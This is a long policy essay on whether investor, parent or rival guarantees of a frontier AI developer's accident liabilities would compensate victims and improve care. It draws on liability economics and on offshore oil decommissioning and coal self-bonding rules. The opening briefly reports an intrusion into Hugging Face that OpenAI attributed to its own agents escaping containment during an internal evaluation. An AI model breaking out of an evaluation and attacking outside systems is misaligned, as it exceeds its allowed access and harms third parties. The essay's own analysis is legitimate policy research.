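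The wording of the trigger would determine how soon Hugging Face could claim payment from Microsoft. If the guarantee required a final judgment, Hugging Face might wait for years. A settlement trigger would be faster, but Microsoft would want to approve the settlement, since OpenAI might otherwise agree to pay too much at Microsoft's expense. Under a demand guarantee, Hugging Face could have claimed by writing to Microsoft once it knew whose agents were responsible. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI investigated and published the result, but a victim whose attacker never came forward would not know which guarantor to ask.

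The choice of guarantor would also have mattered. Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). If Nvidia had given the guarantee instead of Microsoft, Hugging Face would have had little reason to claim under it once the purchase was complete, because it would have been claiming against its own parent company.

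## Whether a guarantee would make a developer more careful

A guarantee pays out after an accident, but it could also affect how hard a developer tries to prevent one. The effect is indirect, because the guarantor puts up the money while the developer takes the precautions. A guarantor that can see and influence how a developer tests and releases its models has a strong reason to press for safer models. If it can do neither, the guarantee may improve compensation without reducing the risk of an accident, and may even increase that risk.

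### Shavell's model

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard economic account of why a company that cannot pay for its accidents takes too little care. Shavell modelled a firm with assets y that might cause an accident with harm h. The firm can take care at a cost x, which lowers the probability of the accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, which is the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. But a firm with assets smaller than the harm cannot lose more than it has, so if it is liable for every accident it causes and is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Shavell proved that a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that care then rises with assets.

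In a hypothetical case, a developer with a net worth of $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A $2 billion programme of outside testing and repairs would cut the chance to 1 per cent. This would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so society would gain much more than the programme costs. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion in an accident, so the programme would reduce its own expected loss by just $1 billion, and it declines to spend the $2 billion.

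Suppose a backer guarantees the other $400 billion. The victims would be sure of full payment, but the guarantee would give the developer no new reason to be careful, because it would still lose $100 billion in an accident and the precaution would still save it only $1 billion. The backer would save $4 billion in expected payments if the developer took the precaution. The developer needs another $1 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, and the backer would be willing to pay more than that. If the two can agree on terms and the backer can check that the work is done, the developer takes the precaution.

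| Developer's net worth and guarantee | Developer saves | Backer saves | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, no guarantee | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| $100 billion, $50 billion guarantee | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100 billion, $100 billion guarantee | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 billion, $400 billion guarantee | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
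| $1 trillion, no guarantee | $5 billion | nothing | $5 billion |

A guarantee of $100 billion is the smallest that lets the two companies recover the $2 billion cost between them. It would leave $300 billion of harm uncompensated, so the guarantee needed to change behaviour can be much smaller than the one needed to compensate everybody. Trout (2024) made a similar point about caps on developers' liability in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He thought a cap much above $200 billion would probably not lead developers to take more care, only to do less of the risky work.

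A developer worth $1 trillion would bear the whole $500 billion itself. Taking the precaution would save it $5 billion, so it would do so without a guarantor. Its incentive would again fall short of society's if the disaster were larger. Against $5 trillion of harm, the same developer would still pay for the $2 billion programme, but it would refuse one that cost $20 billion and saved society $50 billion.

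Anthropic, valued at roughly $2 trillion when it listed, looks more like the second developer than the first. Its cash determines how quickly victims could collect, but its shareholders stand to lose the company's full market value, including profits it has yet to earn. Some of that value would disappear after a disaster even if no court awarded damages, because customers would leave. But Trout found that markets discipline companies best for accidents that hurt their own customers and least for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. The incentive argument for a guarantee is therefore strongest for start-ups, subsidiaries with few assets, and the very largest losses.

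### Liability with and without fault

The example assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was at fault. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely.

If courts treated the outside testing as proper care, a developer that skipped it would face a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, an expected cost of $2 billion. A developer that spent $2 billion on the testing would face no liability, so it would just break even. Under strict liability, it would need $200 billion at stake to break even. The guarantor would also have a stronger interest in the testing, which would save it all $8 billion of expected payments rather than half.

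American courts are likely to require proof of negligence in most AI cases, so a developer's incentives may be better than the strict-liability example suggests. This depends on courts knowing what proper care is, as they usually do in road accident cases. But experts may disagree about which tests of a frontier model were adequate, and some of the most important precautions, such as how seriously managers take a worrying result, leave little evidence. A developer that expects courts to overlook a precaution gains nothing in court by taking it.

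### Monitoring

In Shavell's account, making a third party liable reduces risk only to the degree that it has assets at stake and can control the company causing the risk. That control is of little use if the third party cannot tell what precautions the company is taking. Shavell distinguished physical safety devices, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, from conduct such as how well a power company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI developer's backer could easily confirm that an outside laboratory had tested a model before release, but would struggle to confirm that engineers had contained the agents in an internal evaluation, the kind of precaution at issue in the Hugging Face intrusion.

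In nuclear power, outsiders monitor conduct as well as equipment. American Nuclear Insurers, which holds a monopoly on third-party cover for American reactors, sends specialised engineers to inspect them, according to Trout. The utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out further inspections. When managers at one utility ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A backer could carry out similar inspections, but the dismissals happened because the board could remove its managers and the regulator was watching.

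A controlling parent such as Alphabet can demand any test result from a subsidiary and replace its managers if they withhold one. Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares in Anthropic carry no votes, would have to negotiate for access. As cloud suppliers, they can see how much computing Anthropic uses but probably learn little about what it is used for. Anthropic would also have good commercial reasons to keep Google's inspectors out, because Google trains competing models. An independent inspector could solve this by telling the guarantor only whether Anthropic had met an agreed standard.

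A guarantor also needs a reason to monitor the developer. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argued that shareholders have more reason to monitor a company than lenders do, because shareholders gain or lose from almost every change in its fortunes, while their investment absorbs losses before the lenders do. A backer that guarantees only what a developer cannot pay is well protected by the developer's own wealth, and may take little interest until that wealth is nearly gone. If the backer also owns shares, it has a reason to pay attention earlier.

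### Fees that depend on risk

A guarantor can influence a developer without giving orders by charging a fee that reflects the risk. In the example, the backer's expected payment on a $400 billion guarantee is $8 billion without the precaution and $4 billion with it. If the fee falls by the same amount, the developer saves $4 billion in fees by taking the precaution, in addition to the $1 billion it saves on its own account. It then has the full $5 billion incentive, so it pays for the precaution.

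The fee also affects whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the model would earn $6 billion. Without a guarantee, the developer skips the precaution, expects to lose $2 billion to accidents and releases the model. Society would be better off without the model, because even with the precaution, the expected harm and the cost of prevention total $7 billion. A developer charged the risk-based fee would have to pay that $7 billion and would abandon the release. Shavell treated how careful a company is and whether it should undertake an activity as separate problems, since a company can be careful in an activity it should not have started.

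This works only if the guarantor can observe whether the developer takes the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge the same fee whether or not the developer runs the tests, and the developer keeps the saving from skipping them. The same condition applies to compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that requiring insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care, but weakens them when they cannot.

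A developer would be unlikely to buy the guarantee voluntarily, because the whole fee would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Someone would have to require it, such as a legislature, a regulator or a large customer. The fee would also have little effect inside a corporate group. If Alphabet charged its subsidiary $8 billion, the money would stay in the group, and the subsidiary's managers would respond only if Alphabet judged them on the subsidiary's profits. At Anthropic the fee would be a cost to other shareholders, which makes it one of the more promising tools for an investor without votes.

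### Covenants and the right to recover

A backer could also write safety conditions into the guarantee agreement. Lenders use similar conditions, called covenants, to stop borrowers from taking on more risk after getting the loan. Anthropic might promise Amazon not to release a model until an independent auditor had approved its safeguards. A breach could raise the fee or require Anthropic to deposit money with Amazon.

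The penalty for breaking a guarantee's safety terms must fall on the developer. One of the insurers' tools Trout lists is refusing to pay claims when a policyholder has broken the terms of its policy. That threat may deter a policyholder, but in a guarantee for accident victims it would remove their protection exactly when the developer had been reckless. The victims did not agree to the terms and could not have enforced them. A better guarantee would require Amazon, as guarantor, to pay them regardless and let it pursue Anthropic for the breach.

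A controlling parent needs covenants less, since it can change its subsidiary's plans directly. For an outside investor, covenants are the main substitute for a vote, but they are weaker because they cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw. A board can respond to a new danger on the day it appears.

A guarantor's right to recover what it pays from the developer also helps to keep the developer careful. If an accident costs $50 billion and the guarantor pays on demand, the developer in the example can repay the full amount, so it has as much to lose as before. If the guarantor gave up this right, the developer would lose nothing and would have no financial reason to prevent accidents of that size. Once the harm exceeds the developer's wealth, the right adds little, because the developer has already lost everything and a claim for another $400 billion would not worry its shareholders.

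### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. It is a familiar problem with insurance, which typically pays most of a loss, starting from a low threshold. Trout notes that the problem grows with the amount of cover. A guarantee that covers only what the developer cannot pay creates less moral hazard, because the developer still loses its own wealth first and its owners would not have paid the rest anyway.

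One way such a guarantee could still make a developer less careful is by giving the backer a reason to rescue it after a disaster. In *Environmental Risks*, a theoretical study of bank liability, banks are more willing to refinance a borrower after a pollution accident if they are liable for the pollution. Similarly, a backer facing a $400 billion bill might lend the developer money to keep it trading, hoping to recover something from future sales. If the founders expected to keep their company after a disaster, they would have less reason to fear one. The guarantee could prevent this by stating that the existing owners lose their shares before the backer provides new money.

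A backer's own interests may also favour speed. Suppose that a safety test would delay a model and lower Anthropic's value by $40 billion, mostly because rivals would win the customers. Amazon, with 14.7 per cent of the shares, would lose almost $5.9 billion. If it had guaranteed $400 billion of damages and the test cut the risk by one percentage point, its expected liability would fall by $4 billion. Amazon would therefore prefer the early release, even though much of Anthropic's loss from waiting would be a gain to competitors and so no loss to society. A larger stake gives a guarantor more power over the developer but also a larger share of the loss from delay, and a parent that owned the whole developer would lose the full $40 billion.

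### When a liable financier makes accidents more likely

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, studied American environmental law, which had begun to hold lenders responsible for their borrowers' pollution. He found that greater lender liability could increase the number of accidents.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, explain how making a lender liable for a firm's accidents can make the firm's owner less careful. The lender cannot see the owner's precautions, and the owner chooses them according to how much an accident would reduce what the owner keeps. A liable lender must charge the firm enough to recover its expected payments to victims, but it can collect only when there is no accident, because an accident makes the firm insolvent. The charge therefore reduces what the owner keeps if there is no accident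 without changing what the owner keeps if there is one, so the owner has less to lose from an accident.

The same thing can happen to the $100 billion developer. Suppose a precaution costing $980 million would lower the risk from 2 to 1 per cent. Without a guarantee, the developer would take the precaution because it would cut its expected losses by $1 billion. A backer that guaranteed the other $400 billion, and expected the developer to take the precaution, would need a fee of about $4 billion. After paying the fee, the developer would have $96 billion to lose. The precaution would then cut its expected losses by only $960 million, so the developer would stop taking it. The backer would soon learn to expect the higher risk and double its fee, reducing the developer's stake to about $92 billion.

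If a start-up worth $5 billion had to pay for a guarantee of the remaining $495 billion, the fee at a 1 per cent risk would be about $5 billion. That is the company's entire worth, so its owners would have nothing left to protect. Pitchford found that partial liability works better. In his model, accidents are least likely when the total compensation equals the owner's own wealth, because the lender then makes the owner put that wealth at risk but has no further losses to charge for. Victims of a large accident would receive less than under full liability, so in the model compensating victims conflicts with preventing accidents.

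The result depends on the lender not knowing what precautions the firm takes. The judge in *US v. Fleet Factors*, where an American court held a lender liable for a borrower's pollution, thought liability would lead lenders to investigate their borrowers' waste systems and insist on proper treatment. Boyer and Laffont agreed that full liability produces the right precautions and the right amount of lending if the lender can see both the firm's precautions and its profits. They found that when the lender cannot see the profits, full liability leads to too little lending, and partial liability does better.

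They also criticised Pitchford for taking the owner's wealth as fixed. If lenders could choose owners rich enough to pay for an accident, compensation would no longer conflict with prevention. In AI, liability would then push backers to fund a few rich developers and abandon the rest.

Replying to two comments on his paper, Pitchford (2001) later accepted in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* that deep pockets and a creditor's bargaining power weaken the perverse effect. Research described in edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* also suggests that the effect of liability depends on how much banks compete. Where many banks compete, extra liability may raise interest rates, and a low level of liability may be best. A bank facing less competition may instead lower its rates so that the borrower has more to lose and takes more care, which favours a higher level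 of liability.

Anthropic can raise money from many investors, so it resembles the borrower in a competitive market. But a $4 billion fee would be only 0.2 per cent of its value at listing, so Pitchford's effect would be small. A start-up that depends on one cloud company has a more powerful backer and a far smaller stake. A capped guarantee with close monitoring makes more sense there than an unlimited one with a high fee. The effect disappears if a parent charges nothing for the guarantee, which is common when parents guarantee their subsidiaries.

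### A guarantor that fails at the same time

A guarantee is useful only if the guarantor can pay, whatever its effect on the developer. Richard Squire, a law professor, has argued that companies have a reason to give guarantees that they will be unable to honour. *Shareholder Opportunism in a World of Risky Debt* (Squire, 2010) calls this practice "correlation-seeking". *Strategic Liability in the Corporate Group* (Squire, 2011) examines liability among companies in the same group, which tend to do well or badly at the same time.

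Because a guarantor's shareholders have limited liability, a guarantee can cost them nothing if the accident that triggers it also makes the guarantor insolvent. Take a company with $50 billion of assets, mostly AI data centres, and $40 billion of debt. If demand for AI collapses, its assets fall to $30 billion. Its shareholders get nothing and its creditors recover 75 cents on the dollar. Suppose the company had also guaranteed $20 billion of a developer's liabilities, and an accident at that developer had caused the collapse. The creditors and the victims would share $30 billion among claims of $60 billion and recover 50 cents on the dollar. The loss from the guarantee would fall on the other creditors. The shareholders would get nothing with or without the guarantee, and they would have kept any fee the company earned for giving it.

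The main example in Squire's *Shareholder Opportunism in a World of Risky Debt* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) is the insurer AIG. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that obliged it to pay when other people's mortgage investments failed, and had also bought mortgage-backed securities. When the housing market fell, AIG owed money on the swaps just as its own investments lost value.

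Guarantees between related companies can have a more innocent purpose. Anthony Casey, in a summary published by Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2015), argued that they let creditors who monitor a group choose whether to enforce their claims against a single project, when the trouble is local, or against the whole firm, when it is general. This defence works for a bank that monitors its borrower, but accident victims do not monitor anybody before the accident, so a public body would have to do it for them.

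Amazon, one of the largest backers, could probably pay a $100 billion guarantee even after a disaster that sharply reduced its own value. At Anthropic's listing value of about $2 trillion, Amazon's stake was worth some $290 billion, roughly a tenth of Amazon's own market value. If a disaster made that stake worthless and halved the value of everything else Amazon owns, Amazon would still be worth about $1.2 trillion, twelve times the guarantee. Raising $400 billion in a falling market would be much harder, particularly if Amazon had also guaranteed OpenAI and the same disaster had struck both developers.

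A company that borrows heavily to rent out AI chips would be a far worse guarantor, even if it looked rich on the day it signed. It might also be more willing to sign, for the reason Squire gives. A regulator that accepted guarantees would need to estimate what a guarantor would be worth after an AI disaster, and should be suspicious of one that charged little for its guarantee. But the companies with the most influence over developers usually have a lot of their own money in AI. A retailer or an oil company would be a more independent guarantor, but it would know little about how to make a model safe.

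### Evidence from polluters and oil producers

No backer has publicly guaranteed a frontier developer's safety obligations, so the evidence on behaviour comes from other industries. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) studied the US Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling, which made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Courts in some regions already protected parents in this way, so the ruling changed little there. Akey and Appel compared the change in subsidiaries' toxic emissions in those regions with the change elsewhere.

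Emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent where parents gained protection from liability. The subsidiaries had not increased production enough to explain the rise, but they appeared to have spent less on equipment to reduce pollution. This fits Shavell's model well, because the parents controlled the factories and took less care when they had less to lose.

A parent guarantee increases the parent's exposure, so it is reasonable to infer that it would have the opposite effect. The inference is strongest for a group that trains models in a subsidiary with few assets. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) argue in *Managing risk in corporate groups* that groups place more of their units in separate subsidiaries in countries where courts rarely make parents pay for a subsidiary's liabilities. A guarantee would remove much of the benefit of putting a dangerous project in such a subsidiary. The emissions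 study is a much weaker guide to Amazon and Anthropic, because an investor without votes cannot order new equipment. A parent would also get far less feedback on its precautions against a catastrophic AI accident, which may happen once or never, than on its efforts to reduce factory pollution, which can be measured every year.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines the effect of making small companies prove that they could pay. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental costs that they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. The rule reached producers at different times, in a nearly random order, so Boomhower could compare those already covered with those not yet covered.

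About 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. Most of them were small, and the firms that left were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest 20 per cent, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Environmental results, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

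The Texas rule worked partly by removing companies that could not or would not pay for a bond. A similar rule for AI would probably have little effect on Alphabet or Anthropic but a large effect on start-ups. Whether this would be good depends on which start-ups left. Shavell warned that such requirements may exclude companies that do worthwhile work but have few assets. The surety companies that sold bonds in Texas could examine a producer's record and the condition of its wells. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a guarantor could easily mistake a careful young developer for a careless one, or might refuse both.

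### Making rivals pay instead

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes making other developers the guarantors. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the law would make all the others cover the rest. He took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of an insurer that has failed.

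Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness. A formula could use the computing power behind its models, their size and its revenue from AI, much as the American deposit insurer charges banks according to measures of risk. A developer could lower its share by becoming safer, although these three measures reflect size more than care, so a large developer with excellent safeguards might owe more than a small reckless one.

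Friedman expects developers to watch and discipline each other once they share the costs. They might agree on common audits, share tools for controlling dangerous models, or form a mutual insurer that charges safer members less. Unlike most investors, rival developers train frontier models themselves and know which precautions matter. But they also have a reason to hide their work from each other, and a developer could use safety complaints to delay a competitor. Friedman believes genuine safety agreements would survive American competition law, but suggests the statute include an explicit exemption.

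Sharing a guarantee among rivals also weakens each one's reason to act. In the earlier example, the developer was $1 billion short of finding the precaution worthwhile. If five rivals shared the $400 billion excess equally, the precaution would save each of them $800 million. None would gain by paying the missing $1 billion alone, though together they would save $4 billion. They would have to agree on who paid, and each would prefer the others to pay. A single backer would not have this problem, because it would save the full $4 billion itself.

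To limit moral hazard, Friedman would prefer that payments start only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own ability to pay. He notes that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. Payments could instead start earlier as loans that the developer must repay, which resembles a guarantor's right to recover what it pays. He adds that the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable, and a guarantee has the same weakness.

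Squire's concern applies more strongly to rivals than to investors. A disaster that bankrupted one developer might lead governments to restrict the whole industry, and a company such as OpenAI, which depends on new funding, could then be unable to raise its share. Most of the money would have to come from Alphabet, Meta and other groups with large businesses outside AI. Some of these groups already invest in other AI developers. Google would owe a share of Anthropic's excess as a rival developer, even if it had refused to guarantee Anthropic as an investor, because Friedman's scheme does not require consent.

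## Parent guarantees in offshore oil and gas decommissioning

Offshore oil and gas regulators already make companies responsible for one another's decommissioning obligations, sometimes through a guarantee and sometimes without their consent. Decommissioning means plugging a closed field's wells and removing its platforms and pipelines. This work has to be paid for after the field has stopped earning money, and often after the company that built the platform has sold it.

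Suppose a field will earn another $60 million and then cost $100 million to close. A company that expects to pay for the closure would lose $40 million by keeping the field. A thinly funded company could gain up to $60 million, because it can go bankrupt when the oil runs out. Both companies are better off if the first transfers the field to the second, and the loss falls on whoever ends up removing the platform.

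Large companies often transfer fields near the end of their lives to smaller and less experienced ones, according to the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's proposed rule, *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). (OCS is the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control.) More than 30 companies with offshore leases have gone bankrupt since 2009. Decommissioning everything now in federal waters would cost an estimated $35 billion to $41 billion over several decades. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that bonds and other security covered less than 8 per cent of the cost estimated at that time.

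### Who owes the work in American waters

American law keeps former owners liable for decommissioning and may also require current owners to provide security in advance. Suppose a company called Large built a platform, drilled ten wells and sold the lease to a company called Small, which drilled two more. Removing the platform and plugging Large's wells would cost $90 million, and plugging Small's would cost $10 million.

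As the current leaseholder, Small is responsible for all $100 million of work. If it has partners on the lease, the regulator may demand the whole job from any one of them, which is called joint and several liability. If none of them can pay, the regulator may order Large to do the $90 million of work that existed when it sold, although Large no longer has any say in how the field is run. Large is not responsible for the two later wells. Its position resembles a guarantor's, except that it never signed a guarantee and could not negotiate a cap.

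Leaseholders must also provide financial assurance, meaning proof that money will be available for decommissioning. Each posts a basic bond of a fixed amount, and the bureau may then demand supplemental assurance for the rest of the estimated cost. A company can meet that demand with a surety bond, a dedicated account that it fills over time, or a guarantee from another company.

Financially strong companies do not have to provide the supplemental part. The current test is in BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024), the final rule that the 2026 proposal would amend. The rule exempts a leaseholder with a credit rating of at least BBB−, the lowest investment grade, or with audited accounts that would justify an equivalent rating. If one company on a lease meets this standard, the others are exempt too. A weaker company can also be exempt if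 the oil and gas under its lease are worth at least three times the decommissioning cost, because another company would probably take over such a lease if the owner failed.

Before 2024, BOEM also considered a company's compliance record. It dropped this criterion after finding that the number of violations depended mainly on how many structures a company had and was a poor guide to its finances. Some commenters wanted to keep the criterion as a safety measure, but BOEM replied that financial assurance exists to pay for problems and that other regulations exist to prevent them. Companies with good ratings therefore provide no supplemental security, and those with poor ratings may have to cover the full estimate, regardless of how careful they are.

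### The terms of the guarantee

Any company that passes the credit test may act as guarantor, though a parent has the most obvious reason to do so. Before September 2016, about two dozen companies guaranteed other companies' offshore obligations, according to BOEM's *3PG Evaluation Paper*. At the time, the rules limited a company's guarantees to a quarter of its unencumbered net worth in the United States. The 2024 rule replaced that limit with the credit test, so the bureau now depends largely on rating agencies to notice when one company has guaranteed too much.

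If the leaseholder defaults, the guarantor must either do the work or, within seven calendar days, provide the money for the regulator to have it done. The guarantee must also contain a "confession of judgment", a clause in which the guarantor agrees in advance not to challenge the regulator's finding that the leaseholder has defaulted. The regulator can therefore collect almost as quickly as under a demand guarantee, but it must spend the money on the work and return any surplus. It may call on the guarantee before pursuing anyone else.

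Before 2024, a guarantee had to cover the obligations of every leaseholder and operator on the lease. A guarantor may now, with BOEM's agreement, limit its guarantee to a fixed sum or to particular tasks, such as plugging certain wells. BOEM argued that this would not weaken the taxpayer's protection, because the leaseholder must cover the remainder in some other way. The change would also spare a guarantor from answering for companies it had no interest in and little influence over.

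A guarantor that wants to withdraw must give at least 90 days' notice and obtain the bureau's approval, and the leaseholder must first provide a replacement. The departing guarantor stays liable for obligations already accrued, unless the replacement takes them over. If the guarantor's rating falls below the threshold, the leaseholder has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the bureau and find other security. Under the regulations, the main terms apply to every guarantee, even if the document omits them.

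The replacement requirement is the weak point, because a leaseholder that relied on its parent has to find a new surety just after the parent's finances have deteriorated, when sureties are likely to refuse or to demand cash as collateral.

### The 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal

The Biden administration issued the 2024 rule to increase the security the government holds, and the Trump administration proposed in March 2026 to remove most of it. The law firm Bracewell (2026) called the proposal the latest "pendulum swing" after nearly a decade of changes. The proposal would leave the wording of guarantees mostly unchanged, but fewer companies would need a guarantee and guarantors could have lower credit ratings.

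| | Rule of April 2024 | Proposal of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating that exempts a company or qualifies a guarantor | BBB− | BB− |
| Strong former owner | Makes no difference | Exempts the current owner for work the former owner also owes |
| Cost estimate | P70 | P50 |
| Security the bureau would hold | $7.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Yearly premiums | $567 million | $59 million |

Most of the reduction would come from taking former owners' credit ratings into account. Under the 2024 rule, Small must provide security for all the work on its lease. Under the proposal, it would have to secure only the two later wells if Large had a rating of BB− or better. BOEM reasons that a solvent former owner already backs the work as a surety company would, so additional security would protect the former owner more than the taxpayer. It points out that sellers have begun to demand bonds or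 trust funds from buyers.

In 2024 BOEM took the opposite view, saying that ignoring former owners would remove "the incentive to use joint and several liability as an excuse" for not saving towards a predictable bill. The taxpayer may be equally safe under either approach while Large remains solvent. But under the proposal Small has less reason to save, and Large carries the risk whether or not it obtained security from Small when it sold. A company that sold a field decades ago cannot renegotiate the terms of the sale.

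The lower rating threshold has much less effect on the total, but the argument over it applies to any guarantor. BOEM calculates that companies rated BB+ to BB− would add about $1.6 million a year in expected defaults and save $13.7 million in premiums. The calculation uses one-year default rates, which have averaged 0.21 per cent for companies rated BBB− and 0.87 per cent for those rated BB−. At a constant 0.87 per cent a year, a company would have about a 16 per cent chance of defaulting within twenty years, and many platforms last longer than that.

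The bureau thinks one-year rates are appropriate because it reviews companies at least annually and can demand security when one weakens. Its record gives some reason to doubt this. ATP Oil & Gas and Bennu Oil & Gas still had the bureau's waivers of supplemental security when they filed for bankruptcy, and Energy XXI and Stone Energy had obtained waivers less than a year before they filed. These waivers predated the credit-rating test, which the bureau expects to give earlier warning.

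The two versions also use different cost estimates. A P70 estimate has a 70 per cent chance of covering the full cost of a job, and a P50 estimate has a 50 per cent chance. BOEM defends P50 partly because many companies said it was closest to their own estimates. But BOEM had already answered that point in 2024, when it said that the government generally pays more than an oil company would for the same work, and that the security is meant for jobs the government has to arrange.

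Small businesses would have provided roughly $6 billion of the $6.9 billion in new security under the stricter rule, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). The department says the rollback would free money for drilling and jobs. Independent producers and their allies asked the bureau in a joint letter, IPAA's *Comments Re*, to finish the rule promptly with minor modifications. Danenberger (2026), a former federal offshore regulator, wanted the bureau to settle the limits of former owners' liability before it relaxed the security requirements.

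The stricter rule has barely been tested in practice. Industry groups and several states sued over it in June 2024, and in April 2025 a federal court in Louisiana paused the case so that the new administration could reconsider the rule. The government never fully implemented it, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*. Comments on the proposed replacement closed on 15 May 2026, and a June version of BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* mentioned no final rule.

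In July the Interior Department finished merging its two offshore regulatory bureaus (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Critics say this reverses reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

American coal mining shows how a test of financial strength can fail. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a mining company to post a bond for land restoration before receiving a permit. Section 509(c) lets regulators accept the company's own bond without a surety, known as self-bonding, if the company has a long enough history of solvency and continuous operation. The bond is only a promise from the company that already owes the work, so the state has nobody else to collect from if the company fails.

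Under the federal regulations, a company could qualify to self-bond with an A rating on its latest bonds, or by having enough net worth or fixed assets and meeting two limits on its debts. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. A parent could guarantee a subsidiary's self-bond by passing the same tests. The balance-sheet tests used past accounts, which gave little indication of what would happen if the price of coal fell.

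The largest coal companies weakened together. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified to self-bond and asked it to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, followed by Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April. Wyoming accepted a priority claim of $61 million in Alpha's bankruptcy, about 15 per cent of the self-bonded amount, because pressing for all of it might have closed the mines and left the state to restore the land.

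The states avoided the worst outcome because the companies reorganised and largely replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds or other security as they emerged from bankruptcy. But for months the states had depended on those reorganisations succeeding. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office suggested that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

An offshore company whose credit rating exempts it from supplemental security is in much the same position as a self-bonded coal company. However, the bureau's rating test is more forward-looking than the accounting ratios used for coal, and former owners may also be liable for the offshore company's decommissioning. If there is no solvent former owner, the government has only the company's own promise to do the work. A parent guarantee improves on this only if the parent has income that would survive the subsidiary's failure.

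### Fieldwood

The bankruptcy of Fieldwood Energy tested how former owners and sureties respond when asked to pay for clean-up. Fieldwood had bought many old shallow-water platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, most of them from Apache. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2020 with $1.8 billion of debt and about $7 billion of clean-up obligations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fieldwood Energy's Bankruptcy Oil Well Cleanup Plan Approved*.

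Apache had already obtained letters of credit and surety bonds in its favour to secure Fieldwood's duty to fund the decommissioning work, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas (2024). Reorg reported that Fieldwood's finance chief called an agreement with Apache over Apache's old properties the "cornerstone" of the restructuring.

Under the plan, Fieldwood's lenders took some of the better assets in a deal worth about $1 billion, and other properties went to successor companies. Fieldwood abandoned the rest, leaving them to former owners and their insurers. ABI's *Oil Companies Are Ordered to Help Cover $7.2 Billion Cleanup Bill*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the judge let Fieldwood pass hundreds of millions of dollars in liabilities to insurers and to former owners, including Exxon Mobil, BP, Hess and Shell.

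Several former owners objected to Fieldwood's reorganization plan. BP thought it might have to pay $340 million and said it would seek to recover the money, according to OEDigital's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*. Shell opposed releasing Apache from its environmental obligations. Each former owner gained if another paid, and joint and several liability did not settle how they should divide the cost.

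The court approved the plan on 25 June 2021, and it took effect on 27 August after settlements with some former owners and the federal government, according to Davis Polk's *Fieldwood Energy emerges from chapter 11 bankruptcy*. Fieldwood's lawyers at Weil say that the plan resolved all the decommissioning obligations at no cost to taxpayers. The plan resolved them only in the sense that it assigned them to somebody. In 2022 the successor company holding Apache's old properties told the regulator that it could not fund all its decommissioning work, and the regulator ordered Apache and others to do it, according to the annual reports of Apache's parent.

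The bankruptcy also weakened the sureties' right to recover from the debtor what they had paid, a right that a guarantor would want to keep. As ABI's *Swiss Re v. Fieldwood Energy* explains, the plan let Fieldwood sell its assets free of that right, so the sureties could not pursue the assets after the sale. They lost their appeal in 2024, largely because the sale had closed and they had not obtained an order to stop it.

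The sureties also fought Apache over their promise to pay under the bonds, and they were still in court more than four years after the bankruptcy began. In November 2024 the bankruptcy court awarded attorneys' fees as a sanction for violating the plan, according to ABI's *Fieldwood Energy LLC, In re--Zurich Am. Ins. Co. v. Apache Corp*.

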